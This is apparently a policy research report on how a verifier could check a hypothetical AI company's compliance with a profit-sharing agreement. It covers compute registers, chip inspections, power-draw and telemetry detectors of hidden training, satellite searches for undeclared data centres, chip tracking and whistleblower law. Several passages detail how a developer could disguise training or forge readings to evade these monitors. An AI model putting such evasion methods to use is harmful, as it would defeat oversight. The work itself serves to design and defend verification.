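A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over a year needs at least 3,170 chips, or 3.2% of Larkfield's total. About 95% of those chips will have saved a copy in the previous 30 days, so x is about 3%. For a 90% chance of detection, the verifier must inspect about 75 chips over the year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so these inspections would take less than a tenth of one inspector's time. The calculation covers only a run that reaches twice the threshold, because copies saved before the run crossed the threshold are not evidence of a violation.

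Shavit notes that inspectors could check inference in a similar way. If the model copy on a chip matches no declared model, Larkfield has been running an undeclared model. By the same formula, the verifier would need about 240 inspections to catch a hidden model that occupied 1,000 chips all year. But if Larkfield declared the model and hid only the affiliate using it, every copy would match the register.

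Several problems with the scheme were unsolved when Shavit described it. The hardest was telling a real transcript from a fake one. The existing tests relied on rules of thumb, and other researchers had already built fakes that passed some of them. A developer can make faking harder by recording its planned training data in advance, but this doesn't work when the model generates its own data as it learns.

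Inspectors also couldn't reliably tell AI work from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips, and a dishonest developer could run its secret model on those. A sharing agreement can avoid this problem by allowing Larkfield no exemptions, since an AI company has little need for other heavy computing. But the agreement can't make old chips secure, and Shavit warned that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the necessary features.

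### Three technical ways to check a data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent "layers" of verification. Three use equipment, and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. If fully built, each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a weakness in one would not make the whole system fail.

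The verifier has to answer the same questions at each layer: whether the declared models and their outputs came from the declared work, whether the results of tests on them are true, whether the developer has accounted for all the chips at known sites, and whether there are hidden sites. Baker and colleagues note that the system is only as reliable as the least reliable of these answers.

| Technical layer | How it works | Main advantage | Not yet built or solved when Baker and colleagues wrote |
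|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip starts only with approved software and keeps a record of its work that outsiders can check | Gives the fullest view of what the chip does | Thoroughly tested open designs, their adoption in leading chips, and a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its design |
| Network taps | A separate device copies the data that chips send each other and compares it with the declared work | Works with some existing chips | Suitable taps, and a method that proves the chips did only the declared work |
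| Physical sensors | Meters measure power or other physical signals, and a trusted cluster reruns samples of the declared work | Works with existing chips and is hard for the developer to falsify | Suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, and reliable estimates of how much power each kind of work should use |

Customers want protection from hackers, so AI chips already have some security features that verification could build on. But a developer that owns a chip can take as long as it likes to attack it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) starts from the same problem: today's chips produce few readings an outsider can trust, and a developer with enough resources can modify the chips. The trusted clusters needed for reruns do not exist. Baker and colleagues conclude that a developer could probably get around all three technical layers until research has progressed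 much further.

Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of research. They were more hopeful about a secure processor attached to each chip, which could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work. In 2024, they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips.

They also argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. This favours a sharing agreement over a treaty, because a state may refuse to let foreign inspectors live at its data centres, but a company can agree to it by contract. Larkfield's verifier could station staff at each site, install cameras and seal the server cabinets without waiting for a new chip.

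Baker and colleagues also consider rules for sharing the benefits of AI, such as a promise to give other countries access to a developer's best model. The verifier must check that the answers users receive come from the promised model and that the developer has no better model in reserve. If Larkfield had promised access instead of money, it would be tempted to supply last year's model and keep the new one for itself.

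These methods suit large projects best. Baker and colleagues write about thousands of chips working for several months, and warn that small deployments could fall within the margin of error of physical sensors. That margin may not matter for training, but a few thousand chips running a very profitable model could easily fall within it.

### Detecting training from electricity use

Power meters are among the simplest of these sensors, and researchers tested several versions in 2026. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a meter that measures a whole data centre from outside. The method relies on a rhythm in large training runs, where the chips all calculate at once, then use less power while they exchange results, and repeat this about once a second. Inference has no shared rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

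The power draw of a real training run fluctuates at a frequency that drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency often fails. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes. They applied it to five-minute stretches of simulated power data, in which a data centre that claimed to be running mainly inference was sometimes training a large model instead.

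When the operator made no attempt to hide, the method detected at least 96% of the training runs. The false-alarm rate was 1%, or about three a day if the verifier acted on every five-minute result. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, provided it averages each over no more than half a second.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight kinds of concealment. Only one, an extreme disruption of the regular rhythm, hid a large share of the training. Its strongest version escaped detection in up to 73% of the five-minute stretches. But a real run lasts for weeks, which leaves time to accumulate weak evidence. When the researchers combined a full day of readings, they caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Most of the rest would have escaped however long the test continued.

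Concealment required extra compute because the model learned less from the irregular training. In small experiments, the strongest version of concealment needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. A second version needed 267% more, and within six hours the detection method detected every run that used it. If the 93% figure held for Larkfield, a secret run that normally takes 90 days would take about 174 on the same chips. The experiments used a model with only 30 million parameters, however, so the increase for a leading model is uncertain.

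The detection rates are also less reliable than they look, because they come from simulated data. Published measurements support the model of training power, but the researchers had to devise the model of inference power themselves and have not checked it against a real data centre. Other regular work, such as processing a large batch of documents, might cause a false detection. Equipment that smooths a site's demand for electricity could hide the rhythm, and some sites may install it for reasons other than concealment.

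Larkfield also trains models legitimately, so a rhythm in its power use that suggests training would indicate a breach only if it had promised not to train at that site. The agreement could therefore reserve certain buildings for inference and put the meters there. The meters would help reveal secret training, but a secret model earning money through inference would look like ordinary business.

### Measurements closer to the chip

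Sensors on individual chips produce more detailed data. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. They could distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy from the electric current alone, even for models new to their system.

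They also recorded four kinds of disguised training, which slowed the real training by 28% to 69%. They tested a detector on each kind after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the kinds, and between 48% and 88% for the fourth, depending on the model. An extra rule aimed at one short step in training raised detection of the fourth kind to at least 98%. However, a developer might invent a disguise for which the verifier has no such rule.

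A cheaper method uses telemetry, the readings that a chip already reports about its own power, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy in identifying training across nine types of chip, but only 43% to 87% for the most difficult disguised work. The developer's own software collects the readings, so a dishonest developer could forge them or replay old ones. An outside probe avoids that problem, but somebody has to install and guard it.

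Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector to recognize the declared work and flag everything else. Unlike the usual approach, this required no examples of cheating. In tests on one chip, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. It also found all 188 short bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

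The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, Larkfield's 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so the verifier would have to monitor a small sample or investigate only when many chips triggered alarms at once. The detector also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the developer contaminates that recording, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. The verifier can test the detector on known training, but in one of the experiments a faulty detector still passed.

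For a sharing agreement, it would be more useful to measure how much computation a chip did, whatever its purpose, because the verifier could then check that the register was complete. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that total electricity use is a poor guide to the amount of computation. On Nvidia A100 chips, the energy needed for one operation varied about 25-fold with the type of arithmetic and the data. A high reading might therefore come from energy-intensive declared work alone, or from less energy-intensive declared work plus hidden work.

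Even if the verifier knows which type of arithmetic the declared work used, the hidden computation could in theory equal 1.16 times the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster type of arithmetic. In a test, the researchers hid computation equal to 0.41 times that capacity.

The researchers could reduce the limit to 0.059 only by adding strict conditions. The verifier must rerun the declared work, know how fast the chip was running, and assume that the hidden work resembles one of two configurations they measured. No verifier can yet check the chip's speed reliably. If the lower limit held for a whole site, which the experiments did not test, Larkfield could hide about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP every 90 days, almost half of the 10^26 trigger.

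### Compute does not show profit or capability

Even a perfect register would not show what Larkfield earned, because the chip records would be identical whether it sold its model's tokens or an affiliate used them to trade on financial markets. If 10,000 chips run its best model all year, they produce about 79 trillion tokens. Selling these at $10 per million would bring in about $800 million. Using them to trade might earn the affiliate $200 billion, or about $2,500 per million tokens.

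The register is a poor guide to capability for the same reasons that compute is a poor trigger. It is most useful for checking Larkfield's reports of usage and revenue.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed threshold

Better algorithms weaken compute thresholds in existing laws as well as in contracts. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26, which also appeared in a US executive order that, as Kimpson and colleagues note, required reports on large models for a time.

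In the best-known estimate of the rate, researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies this rate over two years to a model that at first needs 10^26 FLOP. The last column is for Larkfield's undeclared site with 30,000 chips, where the training run would at first take 96 days.

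| Time in which the compute needed halves | Compute needed after two years | Training time at the undeclared site |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 29 days |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP | 12 days |
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 to 4 days |

On the middle estimate, Larkfield could train the same model two years later with an eighth of the compute and stay well below the trigger. The compute needed to reach a given level of overall usefulness may fall faster than that, because Epoch AI measured how well models predict text. That measure, like OpenAI's perplexity score, leaves out the gains from later training.

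The agreement could lower the threshold on a schedule, for example by halving it every eight months. But a lower threshold makes violations harder to find. At 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would have to inspect about 610 of Larkfield's chips a year instead of 75. More ordinary training runs would also exceed the threshold, so any payment tied to it would have to be smaller.

A public schedule also can't reflect discoveries that Larkfield keeps to itself. If its researchers find a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten, outsiders will keep using a threshold that is ten times too high. The agreement could require Larkfield to use its best current methods each year to train a small model to an agreed test score. The compute needed would show how far its algorithms had improved, and the verifier could rerun parts of the training to check. Larkfield might leave its best method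 out of the test, but it would then also have to hide that method in the transcripts of its large runs.

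## Finding computing capacity that was never declared

To find Larkfield's undeclared site of 30,000 H100-equivalents, the verifier needs evidence outside Larkfield's control, such as satellite images, electricity records or a supplier's order book.

### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) studies this problem for treaties that limit dangerous AI development. (A GPU is the type of chip that most AI developers use.) The paper starts from the principle that an inspectorate must supervise any group of chips large enough to be used to break the treaty. The inspectorate therefore has to make sure that the chips it already monitors are used within the rules, make sure that newly made chips go to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody declared.

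Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that when a violation needs fewer chips, the search for hidden sites is the first task to fail. Monitoring known chips becomes more expensive because more organisations can break the rules, but it still works. Inspectors watch each chip individually and can cut the power to the whole building as a last resort. Tracking new chips also still works, because only a few factories can make them. Hidden sites become harder to find because a small one gives off less heat, uses less electricity and employs fewer people than a large one, and many more ordinary buildings resemble it.

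Better algorithms make this more urgent. On the middle estimate of their progress, two years from now 3,750 chips could do what Larkfield's 30,000 hidden chips can do today.

An inspectorate that can track every new chip has to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty begins. If the treaty covers every large site, an unlisted data centre is itself a violation. But a sharing agreement binds only one company, so nearly every data centre missing from Larkfield's list belongs to somebody else. The verifier has to find a site and then connect it to Larkfield.

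### What outsiders know about the world's chips

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder and leave about a million chips unexplained, which is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. (They write of chips, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the figures probably measure capacity.)

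Outsiders know less about where the chips are. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres accounts for only 15% of them. It includes only large sites that public sources can confirm, so most of the other 85% are probably in ordinary data centres that nobody has tried to hide.

Most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI also reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on such companies for their compute.

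This makes the million-chip limit a less reliable guide to what Larkfield could hide. If a Larkfield affiliate rents chips from a large cloud company and doesn't declare them, they are still counted among the 15.7 million with a known owner.

### Satellite images and power records

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and has to remove the same amount of heat, usually with cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. The site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than roughly 18,000 square metres have a cooling tower. A row of towers beside such a small building is therefore conspicuous in a satellite image.

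The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable for data centres above about 10 MW. They concede that this figure rests on a single open study of an image classifier, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. The largest one it missed used 3.2 MW, so the study provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. An intelligence agency with better images might find smaller data centres.

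Recognising a data centre in an image is also easier than knowing where to look. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that some sites below 100 MW will be too obscure to appear in news reports or existing databases. A verifier could instead run an image classifier over a whole region. But if the region has a million buildings and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 false positives.

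Power records offer separate evidence, because a data centre uses roughly the same amount of electricity day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also run continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

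The table shows what each method can find if nobody tries to hide the site. The last column is the least certain, because it depends on who decides to talk.

| Size of site | Satellite images | Power records | Human sources, including documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 100 MW | Reliable | The load stands out, though some cryptocurrency mines use as much | Many traces: a large staff, permits, loans and sales records |
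| 10,000, about 10 MW | Mostly reliable, on the evidence of one small study | The utility notices the load but can't tell what it is for | Usually permits and sales records, with fewer staff |
| 1,000, about 1 MW | Poor: the cooling equipment looks ordinary | Poor: hospitals and cold stores have similar loads | Few staff and little publicity, though a sales record may survive |
| 100, about 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign | No distinctive sign among millions of businesses | One supplier or employee may be the only source |

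Deliberate concealment makes all of this less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. For example, a site that generates its own electricity leaves no record with a utility, although its generators may still be visible. TechSpot reported that Epoch AI's researchers relied partly on public satellite images to follow the work when the AI company xAI powered its Colossus 2 data centre near Memphis with gas turbines across the state border. Utility records and satellite images are therefore most useful together. However, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers of verification.

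Larkfield's hidden site would use about 30 MW, so a satellite search would have a fair chance of identifying it as a data centre but would not reveal whose it was. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes a tracker of American projects, many of them registered to obscure holding companies such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, and shows that outsiders can often identify the company behind a project. But Larkfield would need to stay anonymous permanently, while Meta only wanted to do so for as long as possible. Epoch AI also acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it.

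### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. One reason is that developers are learning to train a model across many scattered sites, each too small to attract attention. Another is that only a few companies supply the key parts and equipment for AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the specialised packaging that AI chips need. Three firms make the necessary memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible for now.

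A tracking system would record each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and sale until someone installs it at a known site. The system's main weakness is that a buyer can hide who the chips are really for. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC.

American rules now require chip factories to check their customers more closely. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out checks for factories and packaging firms in its rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). In November 2026, it tightened them for chip designers with links to certain countries. These rules help stop unauthorised designers from getting AI chips made, but they don't require anyone to track a finished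 chip to its user.

Location checks could help find undeclared chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours a method in which servers at known places send a message to a chip and time its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. CSET finds that such a system would be affordable and would produce useful leads, but it has significant shortcomings, and inspectors would still have to visit suspicious sites. Scher and Thiergart explain that a thief who extracts the chip's secret digital key can fake its location.

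No law required these checks in early December 2026. Eastland reported in Bloomberg's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The Act would require a location or inventory check on advanced AI chips sent abroad. In the same week, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software.

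*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal training, points out that a committee version of the Act allows "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise ones. The objection is fair because an operator with notice of a visit can move the chips.

Even a strong version would do little for Larkfield's beneficiary, because the Act is meant to catch chips that buyers abroad divert to China and would not cover a chip that stays in an American warehouse. A sharing agreement should create its own register, in which Larkfield would list the serial number of every chip it owns. Larkfield would also authorise chip makers to tell the verifier what they have sold to the group and its main owners. It could then hide a purchase only by using a buyer that the chip maker didn't connect with it.

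### Identity checks on cloud customers

A developer that rents chips from a cloud company leaves no trace of a purchase. The company knows that it has a customer, but it may not know who controls that customer. Banks have to find this out before they open an account, and several proposals would make cloud companies do the same.

A limited version is already law in the United States. The Bureau's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Suppliers must get a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will give a large amount of computing power to a company covered by the rule. The rule covers companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

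The rule applies above the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than a tenth of the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable. The threshold can be this low because the rule relies on records, which are no less clear for smaller sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. A data centre that doesn't question its customers therefore risks losing its supply of chips.

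According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the Bureau expects suppliers to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make, including checks for indirect ownership. To check for indirect ownership, a data centre has to find out who ultimately controls its customer, which is what Larkfield's verifier wants to know. The rule also requires monthly reports on chips sent to American-owned users in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Each report names the parties and their ultimate parents. If Larkfield's affiliate bought chips for a site in Malaysia under this exemption, an accurate report would name the affiliate's parent.

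However, the beneficiary has no right to see any of this. The checks also look for links to restricted countries, so an affiliate owned by Larkfield's American founders would pass. The rule's legal basis is also unsettled. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had previously advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it had supported a bill to change this. That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, was still a proposal in December 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

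General identity checks on cloud customers, whatever their nationality, also remain a proposal. Only two of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include them. A sharing agreement could create a narrow version by having Larkfield promise to rent only from cloud companies that agree to tell the verifier about any customer with the same owners or directors as Larkfield. Larkfield is a large buyer, so many cloud companies would probably accept. But a dishonest affiliate would rent from a cloud company that had never dealt openly with Larkfield and so had no such duty.

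### How much capacity a windfall would need

Whether Larkfield could hide its machines depends on how many it needs, which depends on what the model's work is worth. Under the earlier assumptions, each chip runs five copies of the best model, and each copy produces about 1.6 billion tokens a year. The table shows how many chips an affiliate would need to earn $200 billion a year. The figures exclude all costs, so the true numbers would be somewhat higher.

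| Income per million tokens | Yearly income per copy | Chips needed (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $16,000 | 2.5 million | 2,500 MW |
| $100 | $160,000 | 250,000 | 250 MW |
| $1,000 | $1.6 million | 25,000 | 25 MW |
| $25,000 | $39 million | 1,000 | 1 MW |

At $10 per million tokens, the affiliate would need more compute than anyone could build in secret. It would need more than OpenAI's total at the end of 2025, which was about 1.7 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's analysis, as reported in ClawdBytes' *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute yet* (2026). It would also need more than the million or so chips that might have no known owner.

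If each copy of the AI earns about as much as a skilled employee, the affiliate needs 250,000 chips. A single site of that size would be among the easiest to find, though the affiliate could spread the work over rented sites. The hidden site with 30,000 chips can produce the whole $200 billion only if each copy earns about $1.3 million a year, perhaps by trading or inventing. Each copy would have to earn tens of millions of dollars a year for the business to fit into a site that satellites would probably miss.

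A hidden windfall therefore requires either many machines or a model whose work is worth far more than a person's. But a model that good is also the most likely source of a true windfall, so the beneficiary has less reason to expect a hidden site to be large. More efficient chips and models would make the site smaller still.

### Suppliers, lenders, permits and accounts

Suppose the hidden site costs $1.2 billion, or $40,000 per H100-equivalent including the building and its equipment. Larkfield could not easily pay this from its own bank accounts, because its auditors would ask what it had bought. A lender would want to know who was backing the borrower. The local authority would need plans, and the utility would need to know why a new company wanted 30 MW.

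Most of these people would know about the site without knowing about Larkfield. A chip supplier has no reason to suspect a legal sale to a company it has never heard of. Suppose ten outside organisations each have a 5% chance a year of discovering the connection, independently of each other. The chance that at least one does is 40% in the first year and 92% over five years. If careful use of front companies cuts each organisation's chance to 1%, the five-year figure falls to 39%. The chance that anyone reports the connection is lower, because some of those who found out would say nothing.

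Larkfield's founders could keep the site out of the company's accounts by paying for it themselves. The $1.2 billion is 0.6% of the $200 billion the affiliate hopes to earn in its first year, and after that year it can expand without a lender. The verifier's best opportunity is therefore before the site opens, because the affiliate still needs money and permission from outsiders.

Renting would be easier still, with no need for construction or planning permission. At $2 per chip per hour, 30,000 chips would cost about $530 million a year. The provider would know how much capacity the affiliate used and that it paid its bills, but might never learn what the model did.

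The income from a hidden site could attract more attention than the machines. An affiliate with yearly profits of $200 billion would be one of the world's most profitable companies. It would need banks, trading partners or customers, and it would draw the interest of tax authorities. A hidden site is therefore most useful to a developer that can also earn and keep the money without being noticed.

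### Hiding a capability or hiding the machines

These difficulties suggest that a developer is more likely to hide what its known machines can do than to hide additional machines. Larkfield can already run its best model on its declared chips, so building another site would not hide the model's ability any better. It would also involve suppliers and staff who might expose Larkfield.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Such outside estimates may reveal a large expansion, but they can't show that a new model does the work of a thousand researchers.

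In the best-documented cases of hidden chips, smugglers hid the chips because export controls forbade their customers from buying them. Larkfield can buy or rent as many chips as it likes, so it would need another reason to hide them. The smuggling cases prove that front companies can obtain large numbers of chips, but they provide little evidence of how often an ordinary developer would try this.

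Larkfield's main reason to hide machines is to hide income. If the affiliate uses declared chips, Larkfield has to falsify the inference register every quarter, which it doesn't have to do at an undeclared site because no register exists there. The claim that developers will prefer to hide capability is therefore strong if the agreement is triggered by capability, but weaker if it is triggered by profit.

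Whether Larkfield would use an undeclared site also depends on how well the verifier checks the declared machines. Suppose the verifier would catch 30% of schemes that run on declared chips and 60% of those that use an undeclared site. Larkfield would then use its declared chips. If better registers raised the 30% to 80%, Larkfield would do better to move the business to an undeclared site.

The verifier should therefore spend most of its budget on declared machines at first, and move money to the search for undeclared ones as the registers improve. Much of that search should concern rented capacity. The verifier can use a cloud company's invoices to distinguish an affiliate's chips from those of other customers, which it can't do with satellite images.

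## Using insiders and outside auditors to learn what reports leave out

A cloud invoice can show that an affiliate rented chips, but not that Larkfield's best model is far better than the one it sells or that its finance team plans to move next year's profits abroad. Some of Larkfield's staff know these things, and the verifier can learn them from employees who come forward, interviews, evaluators who work inside the company and auditors who read its books.

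### What people know that a chip log doesn't show

A chip log records how long a model ran, but the engineers who used the model know whether it helped them a little or did a month of research without them. The accountant who prices a licence for an affiliate knows about the deal before any money moves.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower | Anything the person has seen, including plans | Everything, if those who know stay silent |
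| Protected interview | Differences between what staff do and what Larkfield reports | A rehearsed lie, or people Larkfield keeps off the list |
| Resident evaluator | What unreleased models can do and which model the engineers really use | The affiliate's income, and any model the evaluator never sees |
| Financial auditor | Prices charged to affiliates, payments to insiders and plans to shift profits | The model's capability, and companies nobody has connected with Larkfield |

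Baker and colleagues list who would know about different violations. Researchers, managers and executives would know that a declaration was false. If the violation involved a hidden site, builders, maintenance crews, suppliers, and procurement and finance staff would know too.

Methods that rely on people need no new technology, so a verifier could start using them quickly. But nobody knows how well they would work on a project staffed by a small group of loyal, closely watched employees.

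Baker and colleagues, who write about the use of chips, treat financial audits only as a supplement because a company can forge documents. A sharing agreement should give audits more weight because it concerns money, which auditors examine directly. Forgery is also riskier when the bookkeeper who helps with it can report it.

The ordinary yearly audit of Larkfield's accounts is not enough because company auditors, as a rule of thumb, often tolerate errors of up to about 5% of pre-tax profit. On a pre-tax profit of $300 billion, that is an error of $15 billion, and the beneficiary's 10% share of that amount is $1.5 billion. The agreement's auditor needs a much lower tolerance.

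### How interviews can protect the people who talk

Encrypted email doesn't help an employee whose employer controls the computer or has a camera in the room. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer regularly send relevant staff to a nearby office that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the length of a visit wouldn't identify an informant.

At the office, each employee reads the company's declarations about their own work and says whether they are accurate. An engineer at Larkfield might read that the private model worked on three research projects and know of a fourth. The engineer can report the omission without knowing that the fourth project breaches an agreement or deciding to become a whistleblower.

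Larkfield might leave the best-informed people off the list. The verifier can look for missing names in research papers and on social media, and it can ask colleagues. Larkfield will worry that interviews are a way to collect trade secrets. The two sides can agree on the permitted questions in advance, and employees can tell Larkfield if an interviewer goes beyond them.

Random interviews alone are a weak check. Suppose 20 of Larkfield's 2,000 employees know about the affiliate. If the verifier interviews 100 employees at random, it has a 64% chance of meeting at least one of the 20, and that person may lie. It would do better to interview everyone with access to the best model and everyone who handles payments to affiliates. Better lie detectors would also help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments and employers could abuse them.

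### Whether the law protects an insider who reports a breach

An employee who reports Larkfield risks dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit. California's SB 53 offers some protection, but mainly to people who report danger to the public.

The law protects "covered employees," whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the text published by FindLaw, they may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's AI transparency rules. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the problem. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

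A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell each informant every month what it has done about their report. Each quarter, the reports go to directors and officers, except any who are accused in them.

None of this covers a breach of a private contract. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior. That law would protect an accountant who tells the authorities that Larkfield is deceiving its investors. But if the accountant tells the verifier that Larkfield owes $20 billion under a sharing agreement, neither law clearly applies, because the verifier is a private body and failing to pay a contractual debt isn't in itself illegal.

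Whistleblowing law may cover hidden capability better than hidden profit. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks, and LawAI notes that any employee may report such violations to the authorities. If Larkfield conceals how capable its model is, its published statements about risk may well be false.

The law's whistleblower protections also exclude some of the people most likely to know what a company's reports leave out. An analysis for the California Assembly records that amendments to the bill removed contractors from these protections. Companies often hire contractors to test models. LawAI adds that outside evaluation firms have no protection from retaliation either, and that the state's fine for retaliating against an employee is at most $10,000, although the employee can also sue for damages.

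European Union law protects more people. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive covers contractors, suppliers, job applicants, former staff and shareholders, according to Koivula and Koch's guide for potential whistleblowers. Since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. People with a professional connection to a model's provider can also write anonymously to the EU's AI Office through a secure inbox, described in the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the office promises to say within 14 working days whether it can handle the case.

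The Directive protects reports about breaches of EU law, so it too does not cover breaches of a private sharing agreement. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether a risk that arises only from internal deployment qualifies. They also warn that several member states have put the Directive into national law imperfectly.

A US federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was introduced in the Senate on 15 May 2025 and referred to a committee (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that its main sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and that it was still pending on 5 November. No report of its passage had appeared by early December. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its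 supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says the remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and that no contract could waive these rights. The ban on waivers responds to a complaint in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, which says AI companies allegedly used severance and non-disclosure agreements that discourage staff from going to the government. But the bill wouldn't protect someone for reporting an unpaid private debt.

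The sharing agreement therefore has to provide the protection itself. Larkfield can promise not to punish anyone who reports to the verifier, and can release its employees, contractors and evaluators from confidentiality so they can report. The agreement should let those people enforce the promise directly. Otherwise, an engineer whom Larkfield fires for reporting would have to wait for the beneficiary to sue.

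### Paying for information

A reward can make reporting worthwhile, whereas protection at best leaves an informant no worse off. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people whose information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The informants in a case share 10% to 30% of the money collected.

The programme has brought in more than $6.3 billion in sanctions since 2010, according to Koivula and Koch, but an individual informant is unlikely to receive an award. In the 2025 fiscal year, the SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people, while Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, counts about 27,000 tips that year. That is roughly one award for every 560 tips, although most awards relate to tips from earlier years.

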